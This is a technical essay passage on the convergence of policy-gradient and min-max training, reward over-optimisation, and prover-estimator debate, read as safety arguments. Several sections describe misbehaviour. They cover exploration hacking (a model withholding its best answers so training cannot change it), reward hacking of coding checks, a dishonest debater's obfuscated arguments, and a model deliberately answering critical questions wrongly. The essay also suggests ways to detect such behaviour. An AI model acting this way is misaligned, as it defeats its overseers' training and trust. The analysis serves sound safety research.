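With exact gradients, gradient ascent on such a choice always approaches the best reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that after t steps the reward falls short of the best by at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has at any point in the run. If the model starts by choosing uniformly among n actions, the bound is 5n²/t. For ten actions, 50,000 steps are enough to reduce the shortfall to 0.01.

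From other starts, c can be much smaller. Mei and colleagues tried three actions with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and gave the worst one a starting probability of 0.94. When the best action started at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, the search was close to the optimum after 100 steps. With those two probabilities swapped, it needed more than 7,000 steps to get away from the second-best action. At the start of the swapped run, both good actions beat the average reward of about 0.15, but the weight of the second-best action rises about four times as fast because that action is more frequent. Once it dominates, J is close to 0.9, and the weight of the best action rises slowly because that action has a small probability and an advantage of only 0.1.

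Most reinforcement learning involves a sequence of choices. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new state. A discount factor γ, usually just below 1, multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ. In the tabular case, the policy (the rule for choosing actions) has a separate weight for every action in every state. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that softmax gradient ascent then converges to the best policy. Their theorem assumes exact gradients, a small step size and training episodes that can begin in any state. It does not bound how long convergence takes.

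It can take extremely long. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct processes with S states and at most three actions per state on which the method needs at least about

(1/η)·S^(2^(c/(1−γ)))

steps, for some constant c, to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. The gradients are exact, the model starts by choosing uniformly, and episodes begin in every state equally often, so neither noise nor a bad start is to blame. The important states form a chain, and each takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time that the state two places earlier takes. If one state takes 1,000 steps and we ignore constants, the following ones in this sequence take 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

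The delay again comes from the method. Agarwal and colleagues show that the natural policy gradient needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps to come within ε of the best value, regardless of the number of states. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.07, this is about 286,000 steps. If the trainer knows the rules of the process, linear programming also finds the best policy in polynomial time.

These guarantees assume exact gradients, but a learner that samples its own behaviour must first come across the reward. Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end, and a policy whose weights are the action probabilities themselves. If the policy picks the forward action with probability below ¼ in every state, the gradient is at most 3^(−H/4) for long chains. For H = 600, this bound is below 10⁻⁷¹. In longer chains many higher derivatives are just as small, so the theorems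 about escaping saddle points don't help. A sampling learner would also almost never see the reward. Algorithms that deliberately visit unfamiliar states can still solve the chain with polynomially many samples, so Agarwal and colleagues present it as a hard case only for methods that look for a small policy gradient.

### What changes for language models

In the training of language models, the prompt usually plays the part of the state and the whole answer counts as one action. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, which is why trainers have to rely on samples. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), they sample a group of answers to the same prompt and compute each answer's advantage as

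(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of eight answers is right and earns 1, and the others earn 0. The right answer then has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If all eight are wrong, they earn the same reward, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. When a right answer has probability 10⁻⁶, only about one group in 125,000 contains one, so a learner on the plateau now has to wait for such a group instead of following a tiny slope.

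Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the training objective. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the plain policy gradient is the gradient of the probability p of a right answer, averaged over the questions. GRPO follows the gradient of something close to arcsin √p, which rises 500 times as fast as p at p = 10⁻⁶. But the update grows by the full factor of 500 only if the groups are large enough to contain right answers. With groups of eight, the expected update at this p is only about 2.6 times the plain one.

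The full GRPO objective, given in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), also limits how much the model can change on each batch of answers. Trainers may take several steps on the same batch, and clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction. If each batch raised the better action's probability by 20 per cent, going from 10⁻⁶ to ½ would take about 72 batches, even if every batch contained that action.

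A second term penalises moving away from the starting model. The penalty equals β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. At the optimum in the two-action example, the better action's probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to only 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.1, but to 99.8 per cent with β = 0.005. An optimum of the penalised objective can therefore be far from an optimum of the reward.

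The plateau also appears in experiments. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove that the expected gradient for a prompt is small whenever the reward varies little across the model's answers, even if all the answers are poor. They tested two older models, GPT-2 and T5, on seven text-generation data sets. Three of the sets contained many prompts with poor rewards and almost no variation, and reinforcement learning did little for these prompts. The Adam optimiser did not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, to which these prompts contribute almost nothing. A short phase of supervised training beforehand helped. On some data sets, labelled answers for 1 per cent of the prompts allowed reinforcement learning to reach 96 per cent of the reward it reached with labels for all the prompts.

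A run may also stop improving without converging. In an experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's error stopped falling at 12.7 per cent while its gradient stayed large and the policy kept changing. The paper's own method, which fits the model's probabilities to a target distribution over the sampled answers, ended with a gradient near zero.

### Updates that are not the gradient of any function

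PLS requires a score that improves with every step, and gradient ascent can use J as that score. But many policy gradient programs for multi-step tasks do not follow the gradient of J.

The true gradient of the discounted reward multiplies the contribution of step t by γᵗ. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reviews eight algorithms from a popular software library, all of which omit this factor but still discount future rewards when estimating how good an action is. Only one of the eight papers mentions the omission. Nota and Thomas prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function.

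Their counterexample has two decisions in a row, and the model earns a reward of 1 only if it gets both right. The probabilities of doing so are σ₁ and σ₂, which depend on the weights θ₁ and θ₂. The update is

γσ₁′σ₂ for θ₁ and σ₁σ₂′ for θ₂

where the primes mark slopes. If this were the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of the first component in θ₂ would equal the derivative of the second in θ₁, because both would be the same second derivative of that function. They are γσ₁′σ₂′ and σ₁′σ₂′, which are equal only if γ = 1.

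This does not rule out a score of the kind PLS requires, because a local search step must improve the score but doesn't have to follow its gradient. In the counterexample, neither component is ever negative and the second is always positive, so small steps always raise σ₁σ₂, the chance of earning the reward.

In another example by Nota and Thomas, however, the reward cannot serve as the score. A single weight controls two successive choices between A and B. Choosing A both times earns 1, then −2, then 100, while choosing B both times earns −1, then 2, then −100. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward of each choice counts. The second choice favours B by 4 and outweighs the first, which favours A by 2. Training therefore drives the model towards always choosing B, which gives the lowest first reward and the lowest total, −99. If an update had no score at all, the search might cycle, and the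 argument that places gradient descent in PLS would not apply.

Training a language model usually avoids this problem. Razin and colleagues note that one can treat the whole answer as a single action, or treat each token as an action and set γ to 1. The missing factor makes no difference in either case. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that, without clipping, GRPO's expected update is the true gradient multiplied by a factor that depends on how many answers in the group are right, so an idealised GRPO still has a score for a single prompt. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that a noiseless version improves on the starting model at every step.

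Trainers can retrain the reward model during the run, for example to correct mistakes that the language model has learned to exploit. An answer that used to score higher than another may then score lower. Training still climbs some function between changes to the reward model, but the run as a whole need not improve any fixed function.

### Whether training finds new behaviour

Reinforcement learning could raise the reward by finding answers that the starting model would never give, or by making its rare good answers more common. The plateau suggests that the second route is much easier.

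Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove this for a simplified language model in which training changes only the last layer. Each prompt has one correct answer of N tokens, each token has k possible values, and only the complete correct answer earns a reward. If the starting model gives the correct answer probability α, a policy gradient method can reduce the error to ε after scoring about

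(1/α + 1/ε)/m²

answers, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here m measures how clearly the last layer can separate right tokens from wrong ones. For α = ε = 0.01, the numerator is 200. But a model that guesses ten tokens uniformly from 100 possibilities each has α = 10⁻²⁰, and the numerator is then about 10²⁰.

In the worst case, no other algorithm that learns from these rewards does substantially better. This limit does not rely on any unproved conjecture. It is a black-box limit, because the algorithm learns about the correct answer only by submitting guesses. A small amount of extra supervised training beforehand does not avoid it, because enough training to raise α well above the level of uniform guessing on the hardest prompts would by itself bring the error close to the target.

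Rewarding each correct partial answer removes the barrier, because the model can then find the answer token by token. This takes about N × k tries, or 1,000 in the example. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu ran a simulation that included prompts the starting model had almost no chance of answering correctly. The success rate on those prompts stayed at zero with rewards for only the final answer, but improved with rewards for each token.

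They also compared an actual language model, Qwen3-8B, with its base model on Math500 problems. The trained model had a better chance of success across most of the range of difficulty, but both models had an estimated chance of zero on the hardest problems. This is only weak evidence that training amplifies existing abilities, because a model can fail a limited number of attempts and still have some chance of success, and because the comparison does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of post-training.

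Experiments by others give mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning can extend what a base model can do. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite three papers from 2025 which found that it mostly sharpens the base model's distribution, making likely answers even likelier. For example, squaring the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. In a 2026 paper they cite, sampling from a sharpened base model matched or beat reinforcement learning without further training. Another 2026 paper argues that training with outcome rewards can extend what the base model can do.

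The answer partly depends on what counts as new. A base model given many attempts may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore scores the reasoning and the final answer separately, and argues that rewarding only the answer also encourages correct reasoning. This is plausible if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often, say 90 per cent of the time against 30 per cent for faulty reasoning, because it then has the higher average advantage. A model could therefore learn to reason correctly about a problem even though the right answer was already among its guesses.

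*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding only the outcome is not enough to ensure that a model's reasoning passes either of two tests. The first measures how much the model's answer changes when its reasoning is cut short at various points, and the second checks whether another model can work out the answer from the reasoning.

The theorem by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also allows for gradual progress. Its lower bound is for the worst case, and its model trains only the last layer. In practice, learning to solve easier problems may change the whole network and give it a reasonable chance of solving harder ones. How far continued training can extend this progress is an empirical question.

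A model could also deliberately keep its best answers out of the sample so that further training does not change its behaviour. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* calls this exploration hacking. Exploration hacking could cause harm even if every reward-optimal policy is safe, because training would not reach one.

### When a higher reward means worse answers

Reaching the optimum is desirable only if the reward measures what the trainer wants. For open-ended tasks, the reward often comes from a reward model trained on people's comparisons between answers, and reward models make mistakes.

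Suppose that in the earlier example with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the first action is a worthless answer that the reward model overrates, while the other two rewards are accurate. From the slower of the two starts, training first moves to the second action and stays on a plateau near it for thousands of steps, then converges to the worthless answer. The measured reward rises from 0.9 to 1 while the true quality falls from 0.9 to 0, so it would have been better to stop training on the plateau.

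*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect in a synthetic setting. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, and other reward models, the proxies, learned from its labels. As language models trained on a proxy moved away from their starting point, their gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve that fits the gold score is

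R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. Whatever their values, the whole gain is gone at e ≈ 2.7 times the distance of the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and is back to zero when d is about 7.4.

Larger language models gained less from this optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, so it offered no clear advantage over stopping earlier.

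The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, and used GPT-4 to judge quality. The formula for R(d) fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Longer answers are an easy feature for such training to exploit, but correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier work often took the proxy as given. It treats the amount of preference data and the permitted distance from the starting model as two separate budgets, since a proxy trained on few comparisons may be reliable only close to that model.

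Quality can start to decline while the proxy reward is still rising, well before the model reaches any optimum of that reward. Even if such an optimum were computationally hard to find, that would not stop an ordinary training run from going past the best stopping point.

Rewards that a program can check are harder to exploit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book for practitioners, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, for instance by running tests on code, but concedes that most open-ended helpfulness has no such check. Models can also exploit flaws in these checks. According to AISI, reward hacking in coding tasks is well documented in frontier models, and developers repair the environments where they notice it. AISI expects this process to miss the hacks that are harder to catch.

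## Training models against each other

A model trained against a fixed reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws. One alternative is to train a second model to find flaws in the first model's answers. Each model's reward then depends on what the other currently does, and there may be no single score for training to improve.

### Why opposed goals can leave no common score

Take the function f(x, y) = xy. One player controls x and tries to make f small, while the other controls y and tries to make it large. At (0, 0) neither can gain by moving alone, so this point is an equilibrium. If both players take a gradient step at the same moment, the update, known as gradient descent-ascent, is

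x' = x − ηy and y' = y + ηx

Squaring and adding gives x'² + y'² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so each step moves the players further from the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, players who start at distance 1 spiral out to distance 145 after 1,000 steps.

Smaller steps slow the spiral, and with infinitely small steps the players move in a circle. No score can keep improving around the circle, because the players return to where they started. The argument that places gradient descent in PLS needs a score that keeps improving, so it fails here. If both players were minimizing f = xy, f itself would be such a score.

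The method causes the spiral, though, and the equilibrium is easy to find. Efficient algorithms exist whenever f is convex in x and concave in y, and xy meets both conditions because it is linear in each variable. The hardness results concern functions without this structure.

### Hardness at moderate precision

Without convexity, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose one player chooses x to minimize f(x, y) = (x − y)² and the other chooses y to maximize it, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If x and y are equal, the second player can raise f by changing y, and if they differ, the first can lower f by moving x closer to y. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether even an approximate equilibrium exists.

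They therefore study local equilibria, where neither player can gain more than ε by moving at most δ. If δ is below √(2ε/L), Brouwer's theorem guarantees one exists. In the example L is 4, so ε = 0.01 allows δ = 0.07. At x = y = ½, moving y by 0.07 gains only 0.0049, so this point qualifies.

Finding a local equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when L, 1/ε and 1/δ grow only polynomially with the number of variables, so coarse precision doesn't help the way it does in minimisation. In minimisation, gradient descent can take many steps only if f has a long way to fall. When the players have opposed goals, x's moves lower f and y's moves raise it. If they alternate, f can repeatedly fall by 1 and rise by 1 along an exponentially long path while staying within a narrow range. A high-dimensional cube has room for such a path without fine detail, and the value of f at a point on the path gives little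 information about how far along that point is.

The proof by Daskalakis and colleagues uses coupled constraints, which force x to stay close to y. Two models in training face no such restriction, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) proves PPAD-hardness even when every variable can range freely between 0 and 1, so no algorithm can solve the problem in time polynomial in its size and 1/ε unless PPAD = P.

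Hardness proofs for Nash equilibria often make one player imitate the other. This fails when the players have opposed goals, because the imitated player gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead encode a circuit in which a bit is 1 if the two players' values are far apart and 0 if they are close. Some false solutions are unavoidable, and in these the values are close together where the circuit requires a 1. The construction embeds a second PPAD-hard problem at these points, so that any false solution always solves that problem. Fearnley and colleagues similarly embedded labyrinths at the unavoidable stationary points of their construction.

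Two later papers strengthen the result. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) proves, without any conjecture, that a black-box method needs a number of queries exponential in 1/ε or in the number of variables. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, show that the problem is PPAD-hard even for quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms. These functions look almost as simple as xy, but they must contain products of two variables that belong to the same player. Otherwise f would be linear in each player's variables, and linear programming would find an equilibrium. (With coupled constraints that differ between the players, even that case is PPAD-hard, according to *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024).)

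### One variable per player

With only two variables in total, hardness again depends on fine precision. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) prove that finding an approximate fixed point of gradient descent-ascent on the unit square is CLS-hard. Their reduction adapts the landscape of Fearnley and colleagues so that paths fall along x and rise along y. They also prove that a deterministic black-box method needs about 1/√ε queries, which is 1,000 at ε = 10⁻⁶ if the hidden constant is 1. The problem is easy at moderate precision, because checking every point of a fine enough grid takes a number of queries polynomial in 1/ε.

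Players with the same goal can face a hard problem too. Kontogiannis and colleagues consider two players who each choose a number between 0 and 1 and share one cost, whose slope is at most 1. They look for a point where neither player can lower the cost by more than ε by moving at most r. The difficulty depends on how ε compares with r:

- At ε = r, every point is a solution.
- At ε = r², the problem is CLS-complete.
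- At ε = r³, it is PLS-hard.

The last two cases differ because of curvature. If the slope is zero and the curvature is −1, a move of length r lowers the cost by about r²/2. This is within an accuracy of r², but for small r it exceeds an accuracy of r³, so the players have to avoid such points, as in the search for a second-order stationary point. The hard instances need an r with many digits. But if each player controls many variables, a 2025 result that Kontogiannis and colleagues cite shows that the search is NP-hard even at inverse-polynomial r and ε, for any accuracy finer than r² by a fixed power of r.

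### Debate between a prover and an estimator

In AI safety via debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue about a question and a human judge decides who wins. The debaters are meant to narrow a complex dispute to one small claim that the judge can check. The game is zero-sum, so training is a min-max problem, and the theoretical guarantees apply to play at equilibrium.

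Early versions of debate had a weakness known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose x is the product of two large random primes. A fast test shows that x is composite but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that x is prime and split the claim into statements that x has no factor in one range of numbers, none in the next, and so on. One of the statements is false, but neither debater can tell which without factoring x. An honest opponent who has to pick out the false one will probably lose.

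Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the opponent has to do. The prover, Alice, answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability that the answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
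2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. A random draw from Bob's probabilities sets each subclaim to true or false, and a fixed rule computes what this implies for the current claim. Alice gains, on average, if Bob's new probabilities contradict his old one in the direction she named, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction.
4. Alice chooses the subclaim for the next round.

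In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so if Alice is honest and eventually catches Bob in an error, she recovers all her earlier losses.

Bob never has to locate a flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, he can give each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice then can't find a subclaim where his estimate is far off, except by luck.

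The number ρ measures how sensitive an argument is to errors. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ per cent chance, and likewise for other percentages. Suppose two thirds of all studies show that a drug works, and the conclusion is what the majority shows. To overturn it, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, and ρ is 4. In a proof that needs every one of its q steps, a single error is enough and ρ is q. (The 2025 preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. A revision in July 2026 corrected it.)

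The theorem has two halves. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, honest play earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average over d rounds, whatever Bob does. Conversely, for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to

(share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is as small as one likes, at a price in computation. Lying therefore costs her reward. It follows that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, meaning that Alice commits to a strategy first, Bob responds to it nearly as well as possible, and Alice has chosen nearly the best strategy given how he will respond.

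"Nearly" means to within ε/ρ^(d+1). For ρ = 4, three rounds and 95 per cent correct answers, this is about 0.00004. If d grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, the required precision is inverse-polynomial, the range where general min-max problems are PPAD-hard. Nobody appears to have built those hard instances out of debates, so this doesn't show that debate training is hard, but it does mean we can't rely on the usual reassurance that coarse precision is enough. The theorem also requires more than a local equilibrium, because Bob's response has to be good compared with all his strategies, including very different ones.

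Bob also needs more computation than Alice. His circuit has size about q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question, and each gate may call Alice's strategy. With q = 5 and the numbers above, this is about 10¹⁵ × n if the hidden constant is 1. The bound is polynomial in n for fixed q, but it is far more computation than a trainer could run.

Without stability, an honest Alice can lose, so the protocol is less useful but still doesn't reward false answers. Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, wrote in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) that the protocol does not solve her original examples. An honest debater who argues that a prime number has no factor in any of many ranges also makes an unstable argument. Irving added that Alice and Bob need access to the same heuristics, and that the guarantee fails if Alice is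 a much stronger model than Bob.

### An estimator that exists but is hard to find

The theorem's proof shows that a good Bob exists by constructing one with online gradient descent. The procedure starts with equal probabilities for all 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims. It then looks for a test, built from Alice's own strategy, that can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the correct answers, and shifts the probabilities to defeat that test. The loss at each step is convex in Bob's probabilities, so a standard theorem limits the number of shifts to about 2^q/δ², where δ is the largest advantage a test may keep. The finished Bob's circuit is small because it only has to repeat the recorded shifts.

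But choosing each shift requires the correct answers, which take exponential computation to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the algorithm "cannot be run". In its list of open problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI describes the exponential-time algorithm as "likely necessary" and asks for a proof or a counterexample. It also asks for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time version would work, and for protocols that need a smaller gap in computation between the players.

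This obstacle is different from the hardness of finding local optima. The optimisation in the proof is convex and would be easy for anyone who had the correct answers. A trainer uses debate because they lack those answers, so Bob would have to learn from the game's payoffs instead. The theorem doesn't cover whether he can.

### A protocol with an explicit strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest thing to an answer. It doesn't compute the old estimator efficiently, but its new protocol covers the same class of stable problems without needing that estimator. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim for the next round. After d rounds, the judge checks the remaining subclaim.

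Bob can pick a subclaim to check at random. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, when at most half do. Then she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so a random paper from her two thirds exposes her with probability at least ¼. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper would overturn that majority, and Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive. For other kinds of argument, a linear program gives the probability with which Bob should pick each subclaim, and he then finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

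Over d rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ = 4 and each claim has 99 subclaims, the chance over three rounds is at least 1 in 64, while the full tree has 970,299 final claims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do better by more than a constant factor.

Honesty is a dominant strategy here, meaning that each player's honest strategy works against every opponent on each individual question. This removes much of the min-max problem because nobody has to find an equilibrium. Bob's strategy is known in advance, and an ordinary program could carry it out. Alice would then train against a fixed opponent, which is a single-objective problem, though with a sparse signal. With ten rounds and ρ = 4, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie is only about one in a million per debate.

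Another approach removes the opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which UK AISI's Alignment Project supported, uses interactive proofs with a single prover.

### Weaker equilibria and easier games

Players who keep circling an equilibrium can still be close to it on average. A player's regret is the difference between their average loss and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Brown-Cohen and colleagues quote the standard bound for online gradient descent on convex losses, which is 3DG/(2√T) after T steps, where D is the diameter of the set of choices and G is the largest slope. For xy with both numbers between −1 and 1, D is 2 and G is 1, so each player's regret is at most 0.01 after 90,000 steps. Adding the two regrets shows that the magnitudes of the average x and the average y sum to at most 0.02, so the averages are close to the equilibrium at x = y = 0.

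For neural networks, the counterpart of averaging strategies is to save many versions of each model and draw one at random for every debate, since averaging the weights would give a different model. But the regret bound requires convex losses. If the opponent never changes, low regret means doing almost as well as the best possible strategy. Finding a strategy that good is a global optimisation problem, which is NP-hard for networks in general.

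Kalavasis and colleagues point to weaker targets that efficient algorithms can reach. These resemble correlated equilibria, which are probability distributions over joint choices where no player can gain on average by a certain kind of deviation. Over a full circle in the xy game, for instance, the slope in x averages zero, so the player controlling x gains nothing on average by shifting it a fixed amount. The theorem about prover-estimator debate doesn't cover such solutions, so someone would have to prove separately that they reward honesty.

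A protocol's designers can also build in convexity. In prover-estimator debate, they do this by having Bob state a full distribution over all combinations of subclaims, which accounts for the factor 2^(3q). The loss is then convex in Bob's probabilities, but not in the weights of a network that produces them. Bernasconi and Castiglioni note that many algorithms converge at polynomial rates when f is concave in the maximising player's variables, even if it isn't convex in the other player's.

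The hardness theorems also cover only the worst case, and the games used in training may be easier. Experience is less reassuring here than for ordinary training, since Daskalakis and colleagues report that gradient methods for min-max problems are often unstable or oscillate in practice. But these methods can also oscillate on the xy game, which is easy to solve, so such behavior doesn't prove that the underlying problems are hard.

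There is little direct evidence about debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with one to eight billion weights as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. Larger models replaced the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator five times as often as the prover, consistent with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to keep Bob close to a best response. The estimator's calibration did not improve reliably, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero.

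Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient training can learn, but their results don't establish that. The subclaims often had little to do with the original claim, the judge's labels were noisy, and the smallest prover changed little during training, so the experiment could not show whether two adapting players would settle or cycle. The estimator also learned from the judge's labels instead of the game's payoffs. Guan and Hou suggest calibrating the estimator on a curated set of subclaims before letting both players learn.

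## Which safety arguments need an optimum

The guarantees for debate hold at equilibrium, so they do not apply if training stops somewhere else. Other safety arguments assume a different endpoint, or none. Some are meant to show that a trained system will be safe, and others that it will be dangerous. An argument for safety that assumes an optimum gives no assurance if training doesn't reach one, but a warning that assumes an optimum may still be right for another reason.

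### What the arguments assume

| Assumption about training | Example of an argument | If training stops short | Does PLS-hardness matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reaches a global optimum | Optimal agents usually have reason to seek power | The theorem does not cover the trained model | Little, since global training is already NP-hard in general |
| It reaches a local optimum | No small change to the weights would raise the reward, so training has removed certain bad habits | The conclusion does not follow | Yes, but nobody appears to have proved it for standard networks |
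| It comes close to a stationary point | The gradient is small, so training has almost finished | The claim weakens as the gradient grows | Only at very fine precision |
| It reaches an equilibrium between models | Honesty is the best strategy in debate | One model may still gain by changing its strategy | PPAD-hardness matters more, and can apply at moderate precision |
| It pushes in some direction | Reinforcement learning makes a trait more common | The trait may already have spread | No |

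Arguments about the same topic can belong in different rows. Suppose each round of training removes a tenth of a model's false answers. A model that starts with 20 per cent false answers will have about 7 per cent after ten rounds and 2.4 per cent after twenty. This is enough to support the claim that training makes the model more honest, which depends only on the direction of change. Getting below one false answer in a million would take many more rounds, and the improvement would have to continue through all of them.

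### Guarantees that need convergence

UK AISI's alignment team calls its guarantees asymptotic because they assume enough resources, such as computing time, network capacity and good human data. It wants to combine these guarantees with evidence that training has converged. UK AISI considers tests on current models too weak to establish safety by themselves, and thinks full formal verification may be too hard.

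Its sketch of a safety case for debate has four claims:

1. Training has taught the models to play the game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers if the models play it well enough.
3. The models will behave similarly after deployment.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

The difficulty of finding optima and equilibria bears on the first claim. It can also make "enough resources" more than anyone has. A guarantee that needs 2ⁿ training steps still holds at n = 100, but nobody can run 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

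The agenda acknowledges that learning theory proves convergence to a near-optimum only for convex problems. It expresses hope for results closer to real networks, for instance from singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of the loss affects what a network learns. One open problem listed in UK AISI's *Learning Theory* is whether such theory could be used to detect that a model is at a local minimum. Another is to find a learning rate that would guarantee that debate training converges to an equilibrium that favours honesty.

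A test for local minima would not be enough for debate, because both debaters could be at local optima against each other while one could still gain from a very different strategy.

### When a model can choose its errors

Even a successful guarantee usually covers only a share 1 − ε of cases. Suppose a model answers a million questions and gets 99.9 per cent right, so ε is 0.001 and it makes 1,000 errors. If 100 of the questions are critical and errors fall at random, the expected number of critical errors is 0.1. But a model that aims to cause harm could get all 100 critical questions wrong and still be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

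Ruling out even one chosen error in a million questions requires an error rate below one in a million. In prover-estimator debate, a lower error rate makes the equilibrium harder to reach. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, as before, an error rate of one in a million requires strategies within about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the best, compared with 4 × 10⁻⁵ for an error rate of 5 per cent.

UK AISI discusses partial remedies. Continuing to train the model during deployment would reduce the mismatch between training and use, but the known guarantees for this still hold only on average. Combining many outputs, so that no single one determines what happens, would help if a model gave a harmful answer in one sample out of a thousand, but not if it recognised a critical question and answered it wrongly every time. The list of open problems also includes finding ways to limit what a system can do in the cases where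 it fails.

### Evidence of convergence

A flat reward curve is weak evidence that training has reached an optimum. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0.9, the reward stays near 0.9 for millions of steps while the model almost never takes the better action. The gradient is also tiny, so measuring it would not reveal the problem.

It is easier to show that training has not converged than to show that it has. Finding one small change to the weights that raises the expected reward proves that they are not at a local reward optimum, but failing to find one proves little. Sampling noise also limits how small an improvement anyone can detect. If answers earn 0 or 1 with about equal probability, detecting a gain of 0.001 in expected reward at two standard errors takes about two million answers each from the model before and after the change.

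A model that withholds its best answers, which is exploration hacking, can produce a flat curve on purpose. AISI suggests several ways to look for this:

- Researchers could sample a trusted model many times and keep its best answer. If it solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts, at least one of 64 independent attempts succeeds with a probability of about 96 per cent. A stronger model that still solves the problem only 30 per cent of the time after long training may be withholding answers, although the training may also simply have gone badly.
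- They could train a separate model to predict how much further exploration would gain, which would make such estimates cheaper.
- In debate, they could freeze one player and train the other against it. If the frozen player's reward falls from 0.5 to 0.2, its opponent had a better strategy available and the models were not at equilibrium. If the reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the opponent was not holding back.
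- They could deliberately train models to withhold answers and check how often the other tests catch them.

None of these tests requires a general algorithm for finding local optima, but they can miss problems. The additional training against a frozen debater is itself a search that may fail, and a model that withheld answers before may do so again.

### Theorems about seeking power

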